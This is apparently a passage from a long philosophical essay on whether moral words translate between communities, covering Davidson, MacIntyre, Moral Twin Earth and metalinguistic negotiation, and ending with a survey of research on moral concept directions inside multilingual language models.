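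Assuming that people are mostly right may be a particularly bad policy in ethics. Suppose people in a slave-owning society describe returning a runaway slave to the owner with a word that a dictionary translates as "just". An interpreter who finds the practice monstrous, but wants to interpret the speakers as being right, will look for another translation, such as "lawful". That may be what the word means, or the new translation may hide a moral disagreement.

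### Understanding without translating

Hilary Putnam, like Davidson, objected that this position is inconsistent. He called it "totally incoherent" to tell readers that Galileo had incommensurable notions and then describe them at length. Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, answers that the description and the failed translation can involve different parts of a language. Before Newton, some physicists explained a projectile's flight by its "impetus". A historian can define impetus in English and then show that nobody could construct that definition from the principles of Newton's mechanics. The failed translation is from one specialised vocabulary into another, and ordinary English contains both.

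Sankey also denies that people need to translate a language to understand it. Children learn their first language without having another to translate it into. Bilinguals don't translate while they talk. And if people could understand a foreign language only after translating it, nobody could have made the first translation. A learner may still need charity, the assumption that speakers are mostly reasonable, but can apply it while working entirely within the speakers' language.

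Sankey doubts even Davidson's claim about truth. He imagines a linguist who has mastered a language called Alien that doesn't translate into English. The linguist notices that speakers are prepared to call a sentence "T" exactly when they are prepared to assert the sentence itself. The English word "true" works the same way, so the linguist has good reason to think that "T" is the Alien word for "true", even without an English translation of the sentences.

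These replies show that we may be able to understand something we can't translate. They do less damage to Davidson's conclusion about everyday cases, because the translation failures that Sankey defends are local, within a language that otherwise works, and Davidson had allowed for those. Moral communities are an intermediate case. The villages do not share a whole natural language, as rival chemists in one country might, but most of their talk about grain and people is easy to translate.

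Sankey's distinction separates learning a word from finding an equivalent for it. A hill villager who spends several years by the river might learn to use *ruvan* flawlessly and still have no equivalent to offer back home. The villager could teach the word or introduce it into the hill language, as Wierzbicka's daughters put "fair" into Polish. Sankey says that changing a language to express a foreign sentence is not strictly translation, though he accepts that the boundaries between languages are fluid. People who haven't learned the word can use a mapping to find the closest local word and see where it will mislead them.

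### Questions that do not arise

Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, argues that Davidson refuted only one idea of a conceptual scheme, which Wang associates with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. On this idea, a scheme is a language whose speakers hold most of its sentences to be true, and two schemes differ when speakers of one accept many sentences that speakers of the other reject. Wang thinks real clashes are seldom like this, because people on one side often regard the other side's central claims as neither true nor false.

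Wang gives the example of a Chinese physician who explains a patient's pain as too much *yin* in the spleen. In traditional Chinese medicine, disease comes from an imbalance between *yin* and *yang*. According to Wang, a Western doctor would not call the explanation false, because the doctor can't tell what the physician is asserting or how anyone could justify it. If so, the two doctors are not assigning different truth values to the same sentences, and Davidson's test of whether a scheme is "largely true but not translatable" doesn't apply.

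One could doubt the example, since a Western doctor might well say the claim is false because *yin* does not exist. But it seems right that people can fail to see a question where others see one, and this is a problem for membership profiles. Take again the community that thinks a violent death pollutes the ground, and suppose a researcher asks people elsewhere whether a fatal accident polluted a certain field. Some may answer "no" because they think the field is clean, and others because they have never thought of a field as something a death could pollute. The profile records both answers as 0.

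Mapping by degrees doesn't automatically avoid this difficulty, because a number between 0 and 1 can't record that a question makes no sense to the person answering. Researchers can reduce the problem by offering "the question doesn't arise" as a separate answer and reporting how many people choose it. If 90% choose it for every act on the list, the researcher has found an area where one community has no corresponding concept, rather than a low degree of overlap.

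### Two names for one city

Alasdair MacIntyre brought these arguments into ethics in *Relativism, Power, and Philosophy*, a lecture published in 1985. He thought relativism attracts people who live on a boundary between two communities. *Alasdair MacIntyre On Relativism And The Immigrant* (Chopra, 2016) quotes his description of someone who speaks one language with the older members of their family and village, and another with outsiders. Using either language can mean accepting a whole view of how law and custom relate to the order of the universe, or of what ties a person to the community and the land. Such a person may eventually have to choose which community to live in.

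MacIntyre's example, which Corfield (2006) summarises in *More about MacIntyre*, is Ireland in 1700. Irish speakers called one place Doire Colmcille, "St Columba's oak grove", and by using that name they treated it as the same place it had been since 546. English settlers called it Londonderry, the name of a settlement founded in the seventeenth century. In MacIntyre's view, anyone who used the English name presupposed that the settlement was legitimate. Someone who spoke both languages could use either name but had no neutral name for the place.

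The two communities also had different ideas of justice. Both could agree that common land belonged to nobody. The settlers took this to mean that the first person to enclose it could rightfully become its owner. For the Irish, it belonged to nobody because it could never be private property, so anyone who enclosed it was seizing it illegitimately. MacIntyre argues that each side's idea of justice depends on a tradition with its own account of property, law and good reasons for acting. Someone who knows both traditions can see that a claim that makes sense in one has no equivalent in the other, but they have no neutral standard for choosing between the traditions.

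Chopra, a bilingual immigrant, recognises the experience and is drawn to relativism for that reason, though he admits that his sympathy is not purely an intellectual judgment. Bilinguals are the best available witnesses to what a translation loses, but they can disagree, as the two Swedish readers did about *rättvis*. The experience of moving between communities doesn't rule out that an argument could settle which is right.

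MacIntyre accepts that modern languages, including today's English, are flexible enough to express both Irish and English views. But he thinks this flexibility has a drawback, because speakers of these languages share so few assumptions and authoritative texts that they can't settle their major disagreements by argument. Corfield offers a parallel from mathematics. Mathematicians can restate both ancient Chinese and Greek mathematics in set theory, a very general modern framework, and check each proof there, but they can't learn from the restatement which results were worth proving.

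MacIntyre rejected relativism. In a 1977 essay that Corfield quotes, he describes a person whose whole understanding of events has broken down. The person recovers by finding an account that explains both why the old beliefs made sense and why they were so misleading. He later applied this idea to traditions in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). People may find that their tradition has failed by its own standards and that a rival explains the failure better than they can. To see this, they must learn the rival's language as a "second first language", from within rather than through translation.

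The names Doire Colmcille and Londonderry show what a mapping can miss. A researcher who asked people to point to each place on a map would record a perfect match, because both names mark the same spot. If the researcher asked whether the place existed in 1500, people would say yes for Doire Colmcille and no for Londonderry, so a longer list of questions can reveal part of the difference. A mapping can also state that using "Londonderry" implies accepting the settlement. But however high its coverage, a mapping can't provide a name that the bilingual could use in front of both groups without taking sides.

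The same holds for "theft" when a settler fences common land. A good mapping would show that the Irish word covers this case and the settlers' word doesn't. It would not settle whether the fencing was theft. MacIntyre's argument leaves open whether each community could explain its concept to the other, but it undermines the hope that a translation could be a neutral basis for deciding between the concepts.

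### Extending a thick word to new cases

John McDowell claimed that no neutral description covers the same cases as a thick concept, so an outsider could not learn the word from a mapping's list of cases alone, however long the list. He drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that any finite series of examples can be continued in more than one way. People who use a word such as "cruel" apply it to new cases in the same way because they share a sense of what matters about the cases.

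The river village can illustrate this. Imagine that its households have so far all contained a similar mix of adults and children, and that every division the villagers called *ruvan* gave five sacks per person. At least two rules fit these harvests perfectly:

- Each person gets the same amount.
- Each person gets enough to be equally well fed until spring.

Now a household of six arrives with four small children. It gets thirty sacks under the first rule and fewer under the second. To choose between the rules, an outsider would need to know what the villagers care about when they divide grain. A profile with a hundred past harvests, all scored 1.0, would not help.

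Bernard Williams agreed that an outsider has to grasp the evaluative point of a thick concept to follow its use. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he added that a perceptive observer can do this through imagination without sharing the community's values. An anthropologist can learn to tell which conduct villagers will call chaste, and report it accurately, without wanting to call anything chaste. Kuhn's bilingual is in a similar position. But a historian who has learned what Aristotle meant by "motion" might use the word in that sense for convenience, whereas an anthropologist who sincerely calls a neighbour unchaste has joined in the criticism.

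In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith challenged the claim that the cases have no pattern. People learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new cases. They argue that this agreement would be hard to explain if the cases had nothing in common that could be described in non-moral terms. A defender of McDowell can answer that the cases are alike in how they strike people with a certain concern. Jokes may be similar, since they seem to share no feature apart from amusing people with a particular sense of humour, yet those people agree well enough about which ones are funny.

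The difficulty may also extend beyond moral words. In *MacIntyre and Kovesi on the Nature of Moral Concepts*, Ewin and Tapper consider the philosopher Julius Kovesi's ideas worth revisiting. Kovesi made a similar point about the word "table" in *Moral Notions* (1967). Tables come in many shapes and materials, and someone who did not know what people use them for could not tell which new objects should count as tables. If this is right, learning a moral word from outside is hard partly for the same reason as learning the word for an unfamiliar tool, but people do learn such words by finding out what the tool is for.

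This argument also applies to a mapping by degrees. Graded numbers describe the listed cases more precisely than yes or no would, but they still only record past judgments. Partial correspondence and a remainder don't help either, because the problem is how to extend the mapping to cases without figures. Predicting a random sample of new cases wouldn't be enough if most of them were routine. An outsider who assumed equal sacks per person could be right about ninety-nine households out of a hundred and wrong about the one with four small children.

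Well-chosen anchor cases can help here, and so can the reasons people give. If villagers explain a judgment by saying that small children eat less, the entry for *ruvan* should include that reason. This won't make every future use predictable. When insiders argue about whether it is cruel to keep a hen in a small cage, they may be partly deciding what "cruel" covers, not just reporting it. In such cases there may be no fact about the word for an outsider to predict, and a dictionary should note that insiders are still arguing.

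### Do shared cases assume the answer?

Every profile in a mapping depends on a list of cases shown to both communities, which assumes some of the common ground in dispute. For many cases, this assumption is modest. People in both villages must recognise the same households and sacks and understand that someone is asking whether a word applies, but they need not share the concept of fairness. Davidson holds that any interpretation requires this much agreement, and Kuhn holds that people need it to begin learning another community's words.

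Wang describes such ground as "commonality without neutrality". He thinks people everywhere experience lasting objects in space and time, using some basic concepts they share because of their common evolutionary history. Because this experience already involves concepts, it is not neutral between points of view, but two communities that disagree about almost everything else can still share it.

The assumption becomes a problem when the communities disagree about what happened in a case. For the Oriya Brahmans, a son who eats chicken after his father's death has done something to his father, while an outsider sees only a man having a meal. If the researcher writes "a man eats chicken", the Brahmans may still assume that the meal affects the father's soul. If the researcher mentions the soul, outsiders may reject the description. The two groups' figures then refer to different cases under one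 heading.

One remedy is to use plainer descriptions. "A man built a fence around a hillside where his neighbours grazed their cattle" avoids both "stole" and "acquired". The researcher can then ask people in each community to retell the case in their own words. If the retellings disagree about who was affected or what the man did, the communities are not judging the same case. But a plain description can leave out what people need to know to apply a thick word, which can make their answers less informative. An Irish speaker, for example, may want to know whose hillside it was, in some sense of "whose" that the settlers lack.

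The cases that fail this check are likely to be the ones on which the two communities differ most, so dropping them will make the communities' concepts look more alike than they are. Suppose a word applies fully to forty cases and ten of them fail the check. If the other community's word covers 90% of the remaining thirty, it covers the equivalent of twenty-seven cases. Depending on the missing ten, coverage of the full list could be anywhere from 27/40 to 37/40, or about 0.68 to 0.93. A researcher who reports only 0.90 is assuming that the dropped cases would have matched as well as the others.

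## Can people disagree morally if they mean different things by the same word?

If an Irish speaker in 1700 called a settler's new fence theft and the settler denied it, each may have spoken truly in their own sense of the word. Even if someone had explained the two senses to them, they would probably have gone on arguing about the fence. Their quarrel differs in this way from a similar one that Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, describe as merely verbal. A British diner says that a restaurant's burgers come with chips, meaning French fries, and an American, who takes "chips" to mean crisps, says they don't. Once the diners notice the misunderstanding, they have nothing left to argue about.

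In 1952 R. M. Hare imagined a missionary on an island whose people use "good" as their general word of praise, but apply it to bold men who collect many scalps. The missionary applies it to people who are meek and gentle. Hare thought the two sides plainly disagree, and that they couldn't if "good" meant only "doing no murder" to the missionary and only collecting scalps to the islanders. He concluded that the word has the same meaning for both, because both use it to commend. Plunkett and Sundell retell the story but reject its stereotype of native peoples.

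### Moral Twin Earth

A later version of the argument borrows from Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet called Twin Earth. The liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. If someone on Earth says "water is H₂O" and someone on Twin Earth says "water is not H₂O", they don't contradict each other, because they are talking about different liquids.

Some moral realists think moral words work much like "water". In *Metasemantics and Metaethics*, Schroeter and Schroeter consider Richard Boyd's theory the most developed of this kind. Boyd holds that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates its use, meaning the property that keeps people's use of the word roughly accurate. On his view, people can refer to what is right even if they are badly mistaken about it, just as people once referred to water while badly mistaken about its nature.

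Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles for new wave moral semantics*, are among the sources of a thought experiment against this theory, Moral Twin Earth. With the details that Plunkett and Sundell give it, the argument goes as follows:

1. On Earth, the property that regulates the use of "morally right" is how much happiness an act produces.
2. On Moral Twin Earth, it is whether the act obeys Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow.
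3. The planets are otherwise alike. On both, people use the word to decide how to treat others and what to hold them responsible for.
4. Bob, from Earth, says that lying to make people happy is often morally right. Chris, from Moral Twin Earth, says it never is.
5. If Boyd's theory is correct, Bob and Chris are talking about different properties and both may be speaking the truth, as in the case of water.
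6. But they seem to disagree about a single question, namely whether such lies are right. The theory therefore gives the wrong result for moral words.

The two words apply to different things, so their shared role must make one a translation of the other. By the same reasoning, a foreign word translates as "wrong" if people use it to condemn acts and rule them out, as English speakers use "wrong", even if they condemn quite different acts. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a blog post about the argument, notes that Horgan and Timmons expect the same problem for other theories on which natural facts determine what moral words refer to.

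### How realists reply

*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes two standard replies. Realists can explain away the impression that Bob and Chris disagree, or they can look for a theory of moral language that accommodates it.

*Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the story leaves out too much and loses its force once someone fills in the details. For example, we don't know what Chris, who lives on Moral Twin Earth, would say after seeing a truthful answer ruin someone's life. If enough experience and reflection would bring the two planets to the same view, perhaps one property regulates both words after all. If nothing could bring them together, it is less obvious that Chris's word means "right".

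Janice Dowell argues that intuitions about the Moral Twin Earth case are not relevant to a causal theory of reference. Horgan and Timmons have defended their use of intuitions, for instance in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, a reply to Jorn Sonderholm. A translator has some reason to side with the critics, since a reader's reaction to an imaginary planet is much weaker evidence than the judgment of people who speak both languages.

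Other realists argue that some properties are more natural than others, and that words tend to refer to the more natural ones. If moral rightness is such a property, Bob's word and Chris's word could both refer to it, in which case people on at least one planet are mistaken about which acts are right. Schroeter and Schroeter doubt that anyone can rank properties in the way this theory requires. Even if someone could, the theory would be of little use to a translator, who can observe how people use a word but not which property it refers to.

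*Return to Moral Twin Earth* also suggests that realists could treat moral judgments as claims about natural properties, but the final "ought" before someone acts as an expression of attitude. Bob and Chris could then mean different things by "morally right" and still be in conflict over whether to lie. Realists who give this reply give up the idea that the conflict depends on a shared meaning of "morally right".

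### Arguing about which concept a word should express

Plunkett and Sundell reject that idea altogether. They define disagreement by what people accept, not by what their sentences mean. Two people disagree if one accepts a belief or plan that is rationally incompatible with one the other accepts. The two people need not have spoken to each other. For example, the twentieth-century philosopher David Lewis disagreed with Hegel, who died in 1831, about how to do philosophy.

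People can disagree even when the literal meanings of their sentences are compatible. Suppose someone says, "There is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom," and someone else answers, "No, there are two." On a common account of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both sentences are true. The speakers still disagree because the first also conveyed that there is only one proton.

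In that example both speakers mean the same things by their words. In another, Oscar and Callie are cooking chili together. Oscar says it is spicy, and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. Both have tasted it and know how hot it is, so they are disagreeing about how hot a dish must be to count as "spicy". This matters because cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone agrees that a dish is spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation. Each speaker uses a word in their own way and, by doing so, recommends that others use it that way too.

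The United Nations defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. A 2002 definition from the US Justice Department required pain as intense as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important body function. Someone using the first definition can correctly say that waterboarding is torture, and someone using the second can correctly deny it. They still disagree about which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners.

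Bob and Chris may be in the same position. Each thinks that his own concept should guide how people live and what they hold one another responsible for. These views were incompatible before the two ever met, so the disagreement doesn't depend on a conversation. Plunkett and Sundell argue that one cannot infer a shared meaning from the disagreement alone. They do not claim to have proved that this account of Moral Twin Earth is right.

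They accept that the most basic words may be an exception. People who disagree about torture can ask how they should use the word "torture". But people who disagree about "should" can't ask how they should use it without relying on the concept in dispute, so they may have to share a meaning of "should".

### Is the quarrel really about the word?

Marques (2017) argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiation is neither sufficient nor necessary for a genuine dispute about values. To show that it is not sufficient, Marques imagines an ignorant and sexist art critic who has always refused to praise an excellent painter, but then becomes infatuated with her and writes that her painting is beautiful. His reasons for using the word concern his own interests, not art. Similarly, a factory owner who denies that fumes "harm" anyone only to avoid paying compensation is negotiating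 over a moral word without taking a moral position.

Marques argues that negotiation is not necessary, pointing out that two people can agree on every visible feature of a painting and still disagree about whether it is beautiful, even if they have never met and have no common purpose that requires them to use the word alike. Marques argues this only for aesthetic words but conjectures that it also holds for other evaluative words.

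Plunkett and Sundell can partly answer this, since they hold that people who have never met can disagree about which concept should play a certain role. They also never said that every evaluative dispute is a negotiation. Marques's main target is a later paper by Sundell that makes a broader claim about words such as "tasty" and "beautiful". The case of the critic and the factory owner is a bigger problem for anyone comparing communities. If two groups argue about how to use a word, a researcher still has to ask for their reasons before concluding that they disagree morally.

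Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh, in *The Limits of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, defend the older view that people in a moral dispute normally share a meaning. If a person's habits in applying a word determined what it meant, they argue, it would be too easy to make a moral claim true. Someone could define torture as handing out sweets to prisoners and then truly say that beatings are not torture. Ordinary speakers, however, accept that they could be wrong about what torture is, and they change their minds after hearing evidence or arguments from others. When they do, they think they have learned something about torture, not that they have started talking about something else.

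The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also thought that people can share a concept while using different criteria. He called concepts such as justice interpretive. People share an interpretive concept by taking part in a practice they think has a point, and they can disagree about what that point is and what the practice requires. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he imagines a community with customs of courtesy, such as taking off one's hat to nobles. Its members come to disagree about what courtesy is for and who deserves it. They are still arguing about courtesy, even though they no longer agree on which acts are courteous.

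Both accounts are most convincing when people share a tradition and expect to correct one another. That describes lawyers in one country better than people on two planets without contact. The Irish speaker and the settler fall in between, because they argued about the same land but had no shared standard for settling the argument.

### What a relativist can do with the idea

Disputes between communities are particularly difficult for moral relativists, who hold that what morality requires depends on a community's system of norms. Sodoma (2021), in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, describes a dilemma. Suppose people from two communities argue about whether eating animals is wrong. If they genuinely disagree, it seems that one of them must be mistaken, so their moral systems are not on a par. If they don't genuinely disagree, their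 moral systems don't conflict, although relativists usually say that such systems do.

Sodoma's solution is to treat the argument as a metalinguistic negotiation. Each person says something true by the standards of their own community, and also recommends those standards for using the word "wrong". These recommendations conflict, so the disagreement is genuine. One may also be better than the other, because the word has a purpose, such as guiding how people treat one another, and some standards may serve that purpose better. Someone who learns that another community disagrees therefore has a reason to reconsider. But two sets of standards may also serve the purpose equally well, in which case neither side has made a mistake.

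Relativists who take this view can no longer say that all moral systems are equally valid. They also need both communities to agree on the word's function, though Sodoma accepts that people may disagree about that as well.

Sodoma discusses experiments by Sarkissian and colleagues (2011) as evidence of how people see such disputes. Students read about a serious wrong that a classmate condemned and someone else did not. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. They agreed less when the other person came from an isolated warrior culture than when both were classmates. In the first study, average agreement was 4.4 for the warrior culture and 3.2 for an extraterrestrial whose main goal was to fill the universe with equilateral pentagons.

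Sodoma reads these middling averages as support for the view that a disagreement between communities sometimes, but not always, indicates a mistake. A divided group could equally produce such averages. The standard deviations were above 2 on a seven-point scale, so many students must have answered well away from the middle. Sodoma also acknowledges that the students may have had no clear opinion.

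### Two words that match in only one way

For someone building a mapping, what each kind of match would miss matters more than the debate about meaning. Suppose one market town has the word *marrak* and another has the word *pelu*. In each town, 90% of people apply their word to using false weights, 80% to breaking a promise to deliver goods, and 20% to arriving late. Because the two membership profiles are identical, a mapping based on cases alone would treat the words as equivalent. But the first town's council fines traders who do something *marrak*, whereas in the second town, a trader who does something *pelu* faces only laughter and embarrassment. If a visitor from the first town asks whether a trader's false weights were *pelu*, people in the second town will say yes, but they will be shocked when the visitor asks for the trader to be fined.

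The hill and river villages have the opposite problem, because *keth* and *ruvan* have the same role but different profiles. On the five invented divisions used to introduce the words, *ruvan* covers 0.61 of *keth*, and *keth* covers 0.65 of *ruvan*. Suppose a flood forces the villages to share a granary, and they have sixty sacks for households of two, four and six. A hill villager proposes twenty sacks for each household and calls this *keth*. A river villager replies that it isn't *ruvan*. Both are right about their own words, but the villages can carry out only one division. The villagers disagree about which standard should decide when a household can demand a new division.

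A mapping should record both cases and roles. It would miss the towns' disagreement about punishment if it recorded only cases. Recording only roles would lead it to translate both villages' words as "fair", which would show that the villagers disagree but not why.

### Measuring a word's role

Plunkett and Sundell describe the roles of words but don't measure them. One way to do so would be to make a second profile that lists possible responses instead of acts, and to record the share of people who think each response is appropriate. With invented figures, the result for the two towns could look like this:

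| What others may do | *Marrak* | *Pelu* |
|---|---|---|
| Laugh at the trader | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Tell the trader to apologise | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Take money from the trader as a fine | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The coverage formula works here too. *Pelu* covers only 0.35 of *marrak*'s role, and *marrak* covers 0.54 of *pelu*'s.

The researcher has to separate the effect of the word from the effect of the act. If the question mentions false weights, people may recommend a fine because of the weights, whatever word the question uses. The researcher could say only that a trader did something *marrak* and ask what others may do, or could describe the same act to everyone and vary the word a witness uses for it. In the second town, for instance, half the participants could hear the witness say *pelu* and half a harsher local word. The researcher could then check council records and observe real quarrels to see whether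 people do what they say they would.

Schroeter and colleagues raise a difficulty for comparing words by their roles. They argue that if small differences in how two people apply "torture" show that they have different concepts, small differences in what they think is at stake must show that they associate different roles with the word. Two people would then be as unlikely to give the word exactly the same role as to apply it to exactly the same cases. The words used to describe a role, such as "apologise" and "fine", may also need translating, so the researcher should describe what people do, for example that the council takes money and keeps it.

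A graded comparison at least doesn't require two words to match exactly in meaning, and it can divide one dispute into several. Suppose two communities each have a word for acts that require an apology, but only one community's word also implies a fine. If they apply their words to different acts, they disagree about who should apologise. Whether anyone should be fined is a separate question, and the researcher can look for the word that each community uses to settle it.

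### Choosing between the two kinds of match

When a word's role and extension favor different translations, the choice depends partly on what the translation is for. To predict which traders the second town will laugh at, we need to know the extension of *pelu*. But a translator of an accusation, an excuse or a demand needs to match the role first, because a word with the wrong role changes what the speaker said.

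For a thin word such as "wrong", role should usually decide the translation. If a translator insisted on matching extensions, a community that condemned very different acts would have no word for "wrong", and outsiders could not even report that it disagreed with them. A mistake about extension is also easier to notice than a mistake about role, because people soon find themselves arguing about cases. When only the role is wrong, they may appear to agree until someone acts on the word, as the visitor did. A translator who puts role first risks finding moral disagreement where the two sides have merely classified something differently, but Davidson's principle of charity should limit such errors.

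A translator cannot choose between most thick words by role alone. "Cruel", "selfish" and "dishonest", for example, can all call for blame and an apology. A sensible procedure is to keep the candidates with roughly the right role and then choose the one with the closest profile. This gives *brenn* as the translation of *tolva*, because *osk* has the wrong role.

Sometimes no candidate translation has the right role. If the first town has no word for conduct that people merely laugh at, its translators should borrow *pelu* and explain it. A translator reading a letter from the second town to the council would then say that the writer called the false weights *pelu*, and that people there laugh at such a trader but don't impose a fine.

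## Do language models represent moral concepts alike across languages?

We can ask a bilingual trader whether *marrak* and *pelu* mean the same thing, but we can't see whether the trader uses one concept or two. A multilingual language model is easier to examine because researchers can record its internal activity as it processes each language.

### Finding a concept inside a model

A language model processes text in layers, often several dozen of them. At each layer, its internal activity is a list of numbers, usually thousands long. To find a concept such as honesty in this activity, researchers write pairs of sentences that differ mainly in that respect, such as "I told my boss the truth" and "I lied to my boss". For each pair, they subtract the numbers for the second sentence from those for the first. They then average the differences:

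v = average of (r⁺ − r⁻)

Here r⁺ is the list for the honest sentence and r⁻ is the list for the dishonest one. The result, v, is a direction, and moving the model's activity in that direction makes it more like its activity for honest sentences.

Suppose each list had only two numbers. If one pair has the lists (3, 1) and (1, 2), the difference is (2, −1). If a second pair has (4, 2) and (2, 1), the difference is (2, 1), so the average difference is (2, 0).

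A simple classifier then tests the direction on new pairs. It multiplies each number in a sentence's list by the matching number in v and adds the results to get a score. The direction gets a pair right if the honest sentence scores higher, which guessing would achieve half the time. For example, if the honest sentence's list is (5, 3) and the other sentence's is (4, 6), the scores are 10 and 8, so the direction gets the pair right.

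Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If French examples gave the direction (2, 1), its cosine similarity with the English direction (2, 0) would be 0.89.

Success on new pairs shows that an observer can read the distinction from the model's activity, but the model might not use it. To test this, researchers add a multiple of the direction while the model is running, which they call steering, and check whether its answers change. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, using directions for five moral concerns, including care and loyalty, while 14 models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the score for that concern rose roughly in proportion to how much of the direction they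 added, and fell when they subtracted it.

### Seven values in sixteen languages

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) say in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* that they were the first to look for such directions in several languages. They studied three families of models. Llama 2's training text was about 90% English, Qwen's was mostly English and Chinese, and BLOOMZ's was more balanced, with 30% English, 16% Chinese and 13% French.

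The seven values included commonsense morality, truthfulness, harmfulness and fairness. Some of these names are broader than the examples used for them. The pairs for "fairness" contrasted sentences that fit a stereotype with sentences that don't, such as a mother cooking in the kitchen and a mother working in the yard. A direction derived from such pairs is weak evidence of how a model represents a fair division of grain.

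The directions worked in every language that a model's developers had listed as part of its training text. The worst result was about 65% of pairs, for the smallest BLOOMZ model on Chichewa, a language that made up 0.00007% of its training text. A larger BLOOMZ model exceeded 81% in ten of its twelve languages.

The English and French directions for the same value had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.95, depending on the model, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 for different values. Other pairs of languages matched less well, especially when a model had learned from much more text in one language than in the other. In BLOOMZ, the directions for Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, which together made up less than 1% of the training text, differed most from the rest. In Llama 2, the English directions differed from those for the other languages, which were more similar to one another.

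When the researchers grouped languages by how much training text they had, related languages also had more similar directions. In the smallest Llama 2 model, the similarity of two languages' directions had a correlation of 0.77 with how closely the languages are related and 0.63 with how similar their grammar is. This may be because speakers of related languages share moral ideas, but the directions could also reflect features of the languages that have nothing to do with morality.

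Xu and colleagues tested transfer by using the direction from one language to classify pairs in another. They counted transfer as successful if that direction did at least as well as the second language's own. In Llama 2 and Qwen, directions transferred mostly from the dominant languages to the others. In BLOOMZ, they transferred both ways, except for the languages with the least training text. The one-way pattern therefore probably comes from the balance of languages in the training text, not from anything special about English moral concepts.

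Steering Llama 2 with the English direction for harmfulness changed its responses in eleven other languages nearly as much as steering with each language's own direction did. This may not extend to other moral concepts. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) still lists as an open question whether a steering direction from English text works when the prompt is in another language.

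The study's main weakness is that the researchers used Google Translate to produce all the examples in the other fifteen languages from English datasets. A cosine of 0.95 between English and French therefore shows that the model treats a sentence and its translation alike. French speakers might have chosen different examples or sorted these differently, but the researchers left cultural differences for later work.

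### How moral concepts relate to one another in English

Two studies from 2026 examine how a model's moral concepts relate to one another, using moral foundations theory, which divides morality into concerns such as care and loyalty. Both use only English text, so their results may not hold for other languages.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined three OLMo models. For each of six moral foundations, it used 40 pairs of sentences, each matching a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The directions for the six foundations would nearly coincide if a model only detected moral content, while the cosines between them would be close to 0 if it represented the foundations as unrelated.

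In the smallest model, the mean cosine between moral directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, including tense, topic and grammaticality. The moral directions are therefore distinct but have something in common. The common part might be emotion, since moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, but Reblitz-Richardson did not run the comparison that would settle this.

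The choice of neutral sentences strongly affects the cosine. When six non-moral concepts shared one set of neutral sentences, their mean cosine rose to 0.53, twice the mean for the moral concepts. Comparing cosines between studies that chose their contrasts differently therefore tells us little.

The theory also predicts that the concepts fall into two sets, with care, fairness and liberty protecting individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity holding groups together. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this division, but the test was too weak to rule it out. Six concepts can be split into two sets of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match with the theory would have had a 10% chance of arising at random, above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different sets.

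Two moral foundations can conflict, as when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. On average, a model's directions for the two foundations accounted for only about 12% of its direction for a conflict between them, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. Matching "care" and "authority" across languages would therefore not show how a model represents a conflict between them.

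Yu and colleagues found a different arrangement in larger models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They derived their directions from short scenarios and tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, and loyalty and authority nearly merged in all of them. Care and sanctity were each separate from this cluster. Neither study found the predicted groups, but their results differ on whether care and sanctity belong together. The studies used different models and different measures, so the arrangement may depend as much on the method as on the models.

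Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as evidence that morality has several dimensions and does not reduce to harm. But they chose the categories and supplied examples of each. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped a model's activity for moral sentences without using the labels, the groups hardly matched the foundations, scoring 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A model's activity can evidently differ between categories that researchers supply without falling into those categories by default.

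A direction in a model may represent something broader than morality, even if its scores track people's moral ratings. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found a moral direction whose scores correlated with people's ratings of 464 scenarios, but it also reports that some models conflate moral, grammatical and economic value.

In the OLMo study, Reblitz-Richardson also calculated a second set of directions from 30 published English scenarios. Within the same model and language, the old and new directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. Low cosines are unsurprising with only five scenarios per foundation, but they suggest that much of the 0.92 to 0.95 cosine similarity between English and French may come from using the same examples in both languages.

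### Do moral labels survive translation?

Researchers can also test translation without looking inside a language model, by checking whether a classifier still detects moral content in a translated text. Two studies did this and reached apparently opposite conclusions.

Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, used the language model Claude Sonnet to translate about 50,000 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish. Annotators had already labelled the posts with moral foundations. The embeddings of a post and its translation had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with about 0.30 for random pairs. Skórski then trained one set of classifiers on the English posts and another on the Polish ones, and measured how often a classifier ranked a post with a given label above a post without it. For care on Twitter, the figure was 0.845 in English and 0.835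 in Polish. Across all the Twitter posts combined, authority had the largest gap, with 0.837 in English and 0.818 in Polish.

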